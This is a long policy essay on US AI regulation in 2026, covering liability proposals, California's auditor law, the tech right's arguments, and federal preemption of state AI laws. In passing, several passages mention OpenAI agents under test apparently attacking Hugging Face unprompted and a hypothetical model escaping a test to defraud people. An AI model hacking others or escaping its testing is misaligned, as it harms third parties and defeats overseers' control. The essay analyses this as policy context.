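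The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of case he has in mind. According to the account at Keith's panel, Hugging Face repelled the agents, so ordinary damages might be small. A court following Weil would also have to estimate the chance that similar agents would do something catastrophic, and experts disagree enormously about that. The constitutional limit on punitive damages is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a victim lost $1 million, that would usually limit punitive damages to less than $10 million, far below any figure in the table.

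Liability could also lead a developer to work hard on eliminating the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about catastrophic risk, as Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore set higher damages for failures whose prevention does more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Developers could also hide their near misses, so his scheme would need a duty to report them. OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach suggests that this is a practical concern.

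### Private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorize and supervise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law requires. In return, the developer would receive legal protection, known as a safe harbor, from lawsuits by people whom its customers harmed by misusing its models. Developers could decline to join and remain open to such lawsuits.

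Ball credits the idea of competing regulators to Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that government set the goals, license private regulators, and require each company to choose one and buy its services. Ball would instead make the whole system voluntary.

Besides the usual fear that AI companies would capture a central regulator, he worries that other groups would use it to restrict AI. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and an agency with general power over it would give them one place to lobby. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly. He notes that export controls on chips have had support from both parties, yet the bureau that enforces them lacks money and uses outdated computer systems. Private bodies could raise money elsewhere, and companies might trust them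 with information that they would not give to a government official.

Ball is nearly as critical of lawsuits. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance. He also argues that AI, like electricity or the telephone, will become a foundation for other activity, and nobody can sue the phone company over a swindler's call. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that people will use intelligence for almost any misdeed.

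The comparison with the telephone has two weaknesses. Ball himself says that many of these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection from liability came with heavy regulation. A phone company also can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, while AI developers already train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. Weil draws the same contrast with guns, which can't be made to work for home defense but not for murder, whereas developers can make a model that helps a biology student and refuses to help a terrorist.

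Ball's safe harbor would not cover everything. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, few people would dispute that the company should face liability. Ball has since joined OpenAI, and his proposal would protect his employer from one large class of lawsuits. That is a reason to examine the private bodies' standards closely, but it does not refute his argument.

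The voluntary part of Ball's plan is harder to defend. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to companies with a lot to lose, so a developer that would go bankrupt in any catastrophe has less reason to accept oversight. Developers also choose their overseers, so a lenient body may attract more developers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The plan has safeguards against bodies competing on leniency, but they depend on the government noticing which bodies are too lenient.

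### What California adopted

California considered Ball's bargain and then enacted only part of it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The early version, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later removed that presumption.

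Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider auditors' technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. Companies may pay auditors market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that mislead it, have conflicts of interest, or fail to protect their own computer systems.

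Hiring one of these auditors is voluntary and gives a developer no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might still help persuade a jury, and an insurer might ask for one before setting a premium. These incentives are much weaker than the safe harbor, but victims keep their right to sue.

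Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The two laws place auditors under some government supervision but do not require developers to use them.

In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring third-party safety auditors, the first in the United States according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act would also make audits compulsory, while the White House accord relies on companies to accept an external auditor voluntarily.

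Some Republicans are also interested in compulsory audits. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said in December that legislators there were considering them but wanted to avoid expanding government and were worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, who objected that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure. A financial auditor compares a company's books with accepted accounting rules, but researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for deciding whether a model is safe.

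### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Dickinson Wright points out that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intent, which raises the same problem of proof as the California statute under which a nonprofit has sued OpenAI. In response to the Hugging Face attack, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on October 1, 2026, to extend hacking law to cover this gap.

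MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for operators and developers of AI agents. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

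Hawley's bill, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes it, would not hold a developer liable if it had reasonable safeguards. That is weaker than strict liability, which Hawley's slogan in the same article, "if you break it, you pay for it", suggests and which Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as wanting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. The main question would have been whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable, the kind of question that Weil thinks courts examine too narrowly.

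The criminal penalties could deter an executive even if his company is too poor to pay for the damage. Murphy says executives could go to prison, and in the earlier example that threat might be enough to make an executive approve the $3 billion precaution. It might also make him hide an incident or refuse to release a useful product. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

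RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that holding developers liable is like making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. Reason made a similar comparison to gun makers. The comparison fits RedState's example of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered. RedState also warns that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China, and it doubts that the outgoing Congress will act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the bill and Democrat Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act among proposals that the next Congress may consider.

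### Where populists and libertarians part

Liability appeals to populists because ordinary people can take a powerful company before a jury without waiting for an official to act. Libertarians can accept it because courts act against those who have harmed others, and everyone else can build without asking permission. Neither group has to decide how dangerous AI will become. Hawley told the September hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity, and that he was tired of executives who talked about the end of the world but added "don't blame us".

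They agree less once they discuss particular rules. The strict liability in the AI LEAD Act would apply even to developers that had taken care, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Ball objects even to negligence suits when a customer misuses a model.

They also disagree about how severe penalties should be. Ball thinks injury law became more predictable after many states limited punitive damages, but Weil needs those damages to make near misses expensive. Hawley wants higher criminal penalties and does not seem worried that the threat of prison might make developers too cautious.

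Compromise is probably hardest on the safe harbor. Ball offers it because developers would otherwise have little reason to accept private oversight. Hawley has said "no" to letting AI companies write their own regulations, and he would probably see a private regulator that competes for their business as a version of the same thing. Meanwhile, companies are trying to reduce their liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can shift costs between the provider and its customer, but it can't take away the rights of third parties who never agreed to it.

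Libertarians who prefer courts to regulators may not always get more limited government. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. According to Dickinson Wright, he wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If a judge agreed, OpenAI would need a third party to approve its safety guardrails before it could develop a new model, even though no legislature had passed a licensing law.

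## The tech right's case for building AI fast

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, also thinks product liability should discipline developers and opposes an approval regime, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). But he and others on the tech right believe the country has a duty to build AI quickly and that the federal government should help.

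### A duty to build

Marc Andreessen made the fullest version of this argument in a 2023 essay, *AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen co-wrote the first widely popular web browser and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. He argues that human intelligence produced nearly everything people value, so machines that add to it should improve nearly everything. The benefits he predicts range from curing all diseases to interstellar travel, in a passage quoted in *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon* (Carrigan, 2024). He also expects patient, sympathetic AI to make the world "warmer and nicer", while social conservatives expect nearly the opposite from companion chatbots.

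Marc Andreessen concludes that people have a moral obligation to develop AI. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. Libertarians also cite the deaths that delay would cause, but mainly as a reason for government to stay out of the way. But if developing AI is a duty, government may have to help.

The tech right sees economic growth as part of the duty to build AI. In the interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026), Andreessen said that technology had changed very slowly for fifty years while population growth declined, and that AI and robots were arriving just as the economy needed them. Small differences in growth do become large over a lifetime. Over fifty years, income per person multiplies by about 2.7 if it grows 2 percent a year and by about 4.4 if it grows 3 percent. A policy that permanently cut growth from 3 to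 2 percent would therefore leave people almost 40 percent poorer after fifty years, while a safety rule that delayed the faster growth by one year would leave them about 3 percent poorer. The argument from growth is much stronger against rules that discourage invention for decades than against a few months of testing.

In April 2026 Andreessen argued that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). In June, in a conversation with Girishankar, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and poor infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to progress. If such barriers mean hospitals will take years to use what a model discovers, testing the model for a few more months may not delay cures by much. Andreessen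 could reply that there are already too many institutional barriers and that a testing rule would add another.

Marc Andreessen has less to offer workers who fear replacement. *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, from Common Dreams, a progressive outlet hostile to him, recalls that he had dismissed accounts of AI job losses as "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom because each worker would produce more. But in May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a bot redoes a design as often as its employer likes and "never files HR complaints". Total employment could still grow while employers replaced designers, and populists want to know what would happen to those workers.

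### American leadership

People on the tech right also think national security depends on technical leadership. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) ranked American technology supremacy equal to any other political issue. In Andreessen Horowitz's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed why a safer and richer world depends on American leadership. Sacks has worried about the country's pessimism as well as its laws. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reported his warning that this pessimism could make Americans lose their lead.

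The argument makes a company's commercial success a public concern, and The American Conservative observes that techno-optimists are comfortable equating the interests of the biggest AI companies with those of the United States. These interests often coincide, for example when the military needs better software to defend its networks, but they can diverge, as the right's quarrel over selling chips to China shows.

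### Who gains from fear

Andreessen explains public alarm about AI with the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining lives, while bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal liquor. In Andreessen's version, sincere campaigners spread what he calls a moral panic about AI, and others exploit it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He thinks the AI bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from developers who give their models away.

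According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Andreessen recalled Biden officials telling him that AI would belong to two or three big companies under government control, and that he shouldn't fund AI start-ups. If his account is accurate, it is good evidence that officials wanted a cartel.

Yandle's story explains why bad laws can pass, but it can't show that a particular law is bad. The bootleggers made money from Prohibition, but the Baptists were still right that drinking hurt many families. In August 2026 Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driver's licenses. Fortune answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

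Andreessen also suspects that safety campaigners want to control what people may say. Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) took its title from this part of the essay. He expects people to do almost everything through AI one day, so whoever sets the limits on a model's answers would have far more power than the moderators of a social network. This is a serious argument against political limits on what models say, but a weak one against testing whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

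### What the tech right asks of the state

Critics often treat the tech right and libertarians as one group. In WORLD's *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, Brad Littlejohn, then at American Compass, contrasts social conservatives with "techno-libertarians". He counts Adam Thierer among the "representatives of the tech right" who were angry when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. The tech right and libertarians both wanted that ban, but they differ over government offers to help the industry.

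Andreessen's career began with government help. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile, recounts that he wrote his browser, Mosaic, as a student earning $6.85 an hour at a federally funded supercomputing center. The internet grew out of military research. In his manifesto, Andreessen honors John Galt, the inventor in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* who withdraws his talents from a grasping society, but none of the agencies that paid for this work. A libertarian could reply that the government funded basic science and left private companies to find customers.

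Trump went well beyond basic science on July 23, 2025, when he signed three executive orders on AI.

The order on data centers told agencies to speed up permits, which libertarians generally welcome, and to open suitable federal land to construction. But it also covered power plants and transmission lines that serve data centers, and it told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A factory that needed the same electricity would have no claim to that support. Hayek's argument about central planning also applies here, because officials don't know whether the land and power would be worth more to someone else.

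The export order invited groups of companies to propose packages of American chips, data centers, models and applications for sale abroad. Officials would choose which packages to promote and could support them with diplomacy and federal financing. The Cato Institute defends free trade, but a taxpayer-backed loan to a chosen exporter is a subsidy. Such loans also reward companies for pleasing officials, which is how public-choice theorists expect capture to begin.

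The third order allowed federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The government may choose what it buys, and few people want its chatbots to lecture them. But officials would have to decide which answers were neutral, and a company with one main model might change it for all users to keep a federal contract. That would give the state some of the influence over speech that Andreessen feared.

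The tech right wants the government to buy from AI companies, lease them land and help sell their products, but Sacks, at least, sides with libertarians in opposing public ownership. In June 2026, he called Bernie Sanders's proposal for government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, Fortune reported, while Trump was considering a version of the same idea.

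### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance presented the tech right's case to foreign governments at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of the first such summit, held in Britain in 2023. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's standard and be free of ideological bias, that the administration would oppose excessive regulation, and that workers would share in the gains. He repeated the bootlegger argument, advising officials to consider, when a huge established company asks for safety rules, whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

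He did not dismiss safety altogether, but the dangers he described were mainly political, such as hostile governments using AI for surveillance and censorship. To keep populists in the coalition, he promised workers that AI would make people more productive and never replace them. No government can guarantee that, and he proposed nothing like Hawley's list of jobs reserved for people.

### The AI Action Plan

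*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on the same day as the three orders, turned Vance's themes into instructions for federal agencies. Sacks wrote it with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan gives more attention to AI's dangers than Vance's Paris speech did.

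- On evaluation, the Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to work with developers and test frontier models for national security risks. The authors wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.
- On control, they acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on how to understand models, control them and make them resist attack.
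- On biosecurity, institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screened orders and verified customers. The authors wanted this requirement enforced, because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.
- On security, the Department of Homeland Security would create a center for sharing information about AI threats, and agencies would revise their plans for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI systems. The government would also set standards for high-security data centers.

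Sacks and his co-authors therefore accepted in 2025 that frontier models could become dangerous and that nobody fully understood them. That is hard to reconcile with Trump later calling the safety fears a "hoax".

The Plan did not, however, require any company to test a model or hold one back. Its firmest safety rule required screening of the DNA that laboratories buy. Regulating these purchases makes sense because a terrorist needs the physical material whichever model advised him, and screening doesn't slow AI development. But the rule binds only laboratories that receive federal funding, and DNA screening doesn't stop an AI agent from breaking into other people's computers.

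### Sacks's departure

Sacks had been an unusually well-placed advocate. Trump chose him as AI and cryptocurrency "czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). He kept his career as an investor because he served as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work. He spread those days out, so they lasted until March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Andreessen also joined the council.

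People who spoke to The American Conservative thought Sacks had left a partial power vacuum. They expected at most a policy adjustment, but by the end of June the administration had made Anthropic suspend two models and had begun reviewing OpenAI's next one. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), industry critic Mike Masnick responded by mocking the investors who had backed Trump and arguing that they had wanted access all along. In 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz had complained that President Biden would not meet them, although they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary.

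Sacks's absence and the arrival of models such as Mythos may each have made these restrictions easier to impose. Such models would have alarmed security officials no matter who held his job.

### Who profits

The tech right has large financial interests in AI. Andreessen was a major backer of Character.AI, the chatbot company that bereaved families have sued, and Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks at the White House, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as Mitchell reported in January. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which Masnick thinks makes him an odd champion of "little tech". Spider's Web cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials call Andreessen Horowitz first when they plan to act on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could in effect veto proposals, a claim the White House denies.

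Sacks's holdings drew similar criticism. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he denied using his position to enrich himself.

These people don't all profit from the same policies. Support for data centers helps Nvidia and the large cloud companies most. Low compliance costs matter more to the start-ups in a venture capitalist's portfolio, while an established AI developer might gain from a rule that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. An investor who attacks such a rule out of self-interest may still be right about who would benefit from it.

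Andreessen's interests matter most for claims that rest on his word alone, such as his story about the Biden officials. Economists and doctors with no stake in his firm can check whether AI raises growth or speeds up drug discovery, and the argument that a licensing office would favor big companies doesn't depend on who makes it. But investors are poor judges of how much risk the public should accept, because they keep much of the profit from success and bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

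The same standard applies to the people Sacks accuses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Karpf distrusts AI executives as much as Sacks does, but concludes that they should not be left to regulate themselves.

### The answer to calls for a slower pace

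When Amodei urged the industry in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, Sacks quickly replied, "Go ahead," according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so they could stop building their unreleased models if those were too dangerous. He thought demanding a regulatory framework first would look like blackmail. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, praised him for rejecting the idea that the companies needed Washington's permission.

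Sacks had a point that companies don't need permission to slow down. OpenAI had already paused some of its training without a new law, and Altman said that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. But Sacks's advice does not solve the problem that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. Amodei wanted rules that cover everyone because of this risk.

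Sacks thinks market pressure will push AI companies to make their models safe. He wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. Both pressures are real, but customers care most about failures that hurt them, and less about failures that affect bystanders, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's test. Liability also deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns.

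The next day he told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He also warned that China would race ahead if American companies paused all development. That warning is hard to reconcile with his invitation to the two leading laboratories. If they are the frontier, a long voluntary slowdown would erode the United States' lead about as much as a compulsory one. His statements are consistent only if he expected the slowdown to be brief or not to happen at all.

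Trump rejected any significant slowdown, saying the country could not surrender its lead over China, and he considered the industry regulated enough already. At the end of September he signed a 308-word voluntary accord with technology executives, which he called "almost a constitution", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The accord calls for companies to adopt safety procedures and have in-house teams check their work, but officials had not yet explained how this would happen. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" when companies release new generations of models only weeks apart.

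Founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed the government's restraint. At an event that Andreessen Horowitz helped organize in early October, they expected this restraint to raise profits for companies building defense and security systems. One speaker opened with the size of the market, citing a trillion-dollar defense budget that included $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI.

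## The dispute over state AI laws

Federal restraint does not help AI companies much if states write their own rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The tech right wants Congress to override such laws, but populists and social conservatives have helped block that effort since 2025.

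### Ceilings, floors and no preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state AI laws if it uses one of its own powers, such as the power over interstate commerce. It can also choose how much to displace.

A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal one. Illinois, for example, makes developers hire outside safety auditors. If Congress required only a published safety plan and made that rule a ceiling, Illinois could no longer require the audits.

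A federal floor sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. If Congress set a floor of 15 days, New York could keep its shorter deadline, but companies would still have to report within 15 days even if a state allowed 30.

If a federal AI law doesn't preempt state laws, companies must obey both. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026 after the technology industry asked him to veto it. SB 5 would stay in force under such a federal law, and courts would set aside parts of it only if a company could not comply with both laws or if SB 5 obstructed what Congress was trying to do.

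The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 was harsher than an ordinary federal ceiling on state rules, because it would have barred those rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones.

### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium

The House passed the moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would risk losing funding. Forty state attorneys general objected. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also objected because they didn't want to lose their states' authority. Children's online safety groups feared the moratorium would block state laws on chatbots.

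Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium on his program. His ally Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the conservative Article III Project, called it an amnesty for technology companies. Bannon's audience consists of Trump's most committed supporters, so the two gave Republican senators a reason to oppose the bill provision even though the White House wanted it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve her state's 2024 law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to challenge the laws she wanted to save. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day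 later and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in moving to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly lost. Democrats had 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Not all opponents rejected preemption in principle. Sen. Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had protected children and artists, and her office has since published a long federal AI bill that includes a preemption section.

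### Trump's attempts to get around Congress

In November 2025 Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI rules. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" rather than fifty state ones. The defense bill became law in December without the ban.

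Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the money left over from their federal broadband grants after they had paid to build networks.

Republicans as well as Democrats criticized the order. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" and promised to keep regulating (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). DeSantis was right about the law, because a president can send lawyers to argue that a state statute is invalid, but a court has to agree. The funding threat is also open to challenge, since Congress created the broadband program in 2021 and did not make the grants conditional on a state's AI laws.

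The Justice Department had its task force running in January 2026, but other parts of the plan moved slowly. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous state laws, but its list was still stalled in May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

On March 20 the White House published a four-page, nonbinding framework for legislation, in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator and opposed state laws on how companies develop models. That month House Republican leaders and the administration were also planning to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. The plan was shrewd because social conservatives wanted those bills, but they would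 have to give up existing state protections in return for federal ones that might not pass.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Preemption is implied when Congress never said it was displacing state law but a court can infer that it did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, so the FTC's view would matter only if it persuaded them.

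By then Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI law, which Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, relies mainly on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on either suit, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but legislators had been struggling to repair the 2024 law for some time. A state can also decide that a law isn't worth defending even when the federal government's legal theory is weak.

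### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to preempt state AI laws by statute began on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte is a California Republican who chairs his party's policy committee in the House, and Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft combined federal duties for large frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

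*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named two California laws that the freeze would override. One requires developers to summarize the data they train on, and parts of the other deal with labels on AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with preventing catastrophe, so the freeze was broader than the safety duties meant to justify it.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defended the draft as "cooperative federalism", in which state attorneys general would help enforce a single national standard, and compared it to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is awkward because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution. Labor unions and consumer groups attacked the freeze, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a revolt among progressives in her own state.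 On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make the country worse off overall.

Obernolte and Trahan split the package into separate bills, partly because as a whole it would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations.

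Its preemption clause, Section 9(b), is much narrower than the June freeze. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, submitting to outside audits of it, and reporting safety incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. But the clause no longer has the three-year limit, so a state that lost its power to require audits would not get it back unless Congress acted again.

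A state might argue that the word "new" in the clause exempts laws it has already passed. But under the clause, states also may not "enforce" such obligations, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. As written, the incident-reporting provision also covers security incidents involving any "AI model", while the bill's federal duties apply only to frontier developers. A state might therefore be unable to require a smaller developer to report losing control of a model, even though federal law would not require a report either.

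Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the clause would bind the states as soon as the bill became law, while the system of private examiners replacing state audits would take years to build. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal system was working.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The midterm elections made it harder to pass a bill that would make federal standards a ceiling on state AI rules. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, and Ted Lieu of California, whom they elected to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, has said he would reject such a bill. He said in 2025, however, that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a reasonable standard, and he is drafting a bill that would make federal standards a floor.

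On November 19 Trahan published a summary of changes that would turn the clause on state laws in her bill, the FRONTIER Act, into a floor. The act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the new text by the end of the month. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Losing him would matter because Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump can veto a bill without the single standard he has demanded. At a panel in Washington on December 1, neither the industry's representative nor the privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law soon.

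Under a federal floor, someone must also decide which state laws are "more protective". That is easy when a state sets a shorter reporting deadline. But a state law might cover more companies than the federal law while requiring less of each, and a judge would have to decide whether it was stronger as a whole or compare the two clause by clause. Companies would get a common minimum but not the certainty they want from preemption.

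### Laboratories and a national market

Both sides on the right appeal to an old conservative principle. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from Louis Brandeis, the justice Bannon admires, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can avoid an experiment that fails, and Congress can copy one that works.

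Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports, citing an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, that the developer duties in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft proposed displacing those laws.

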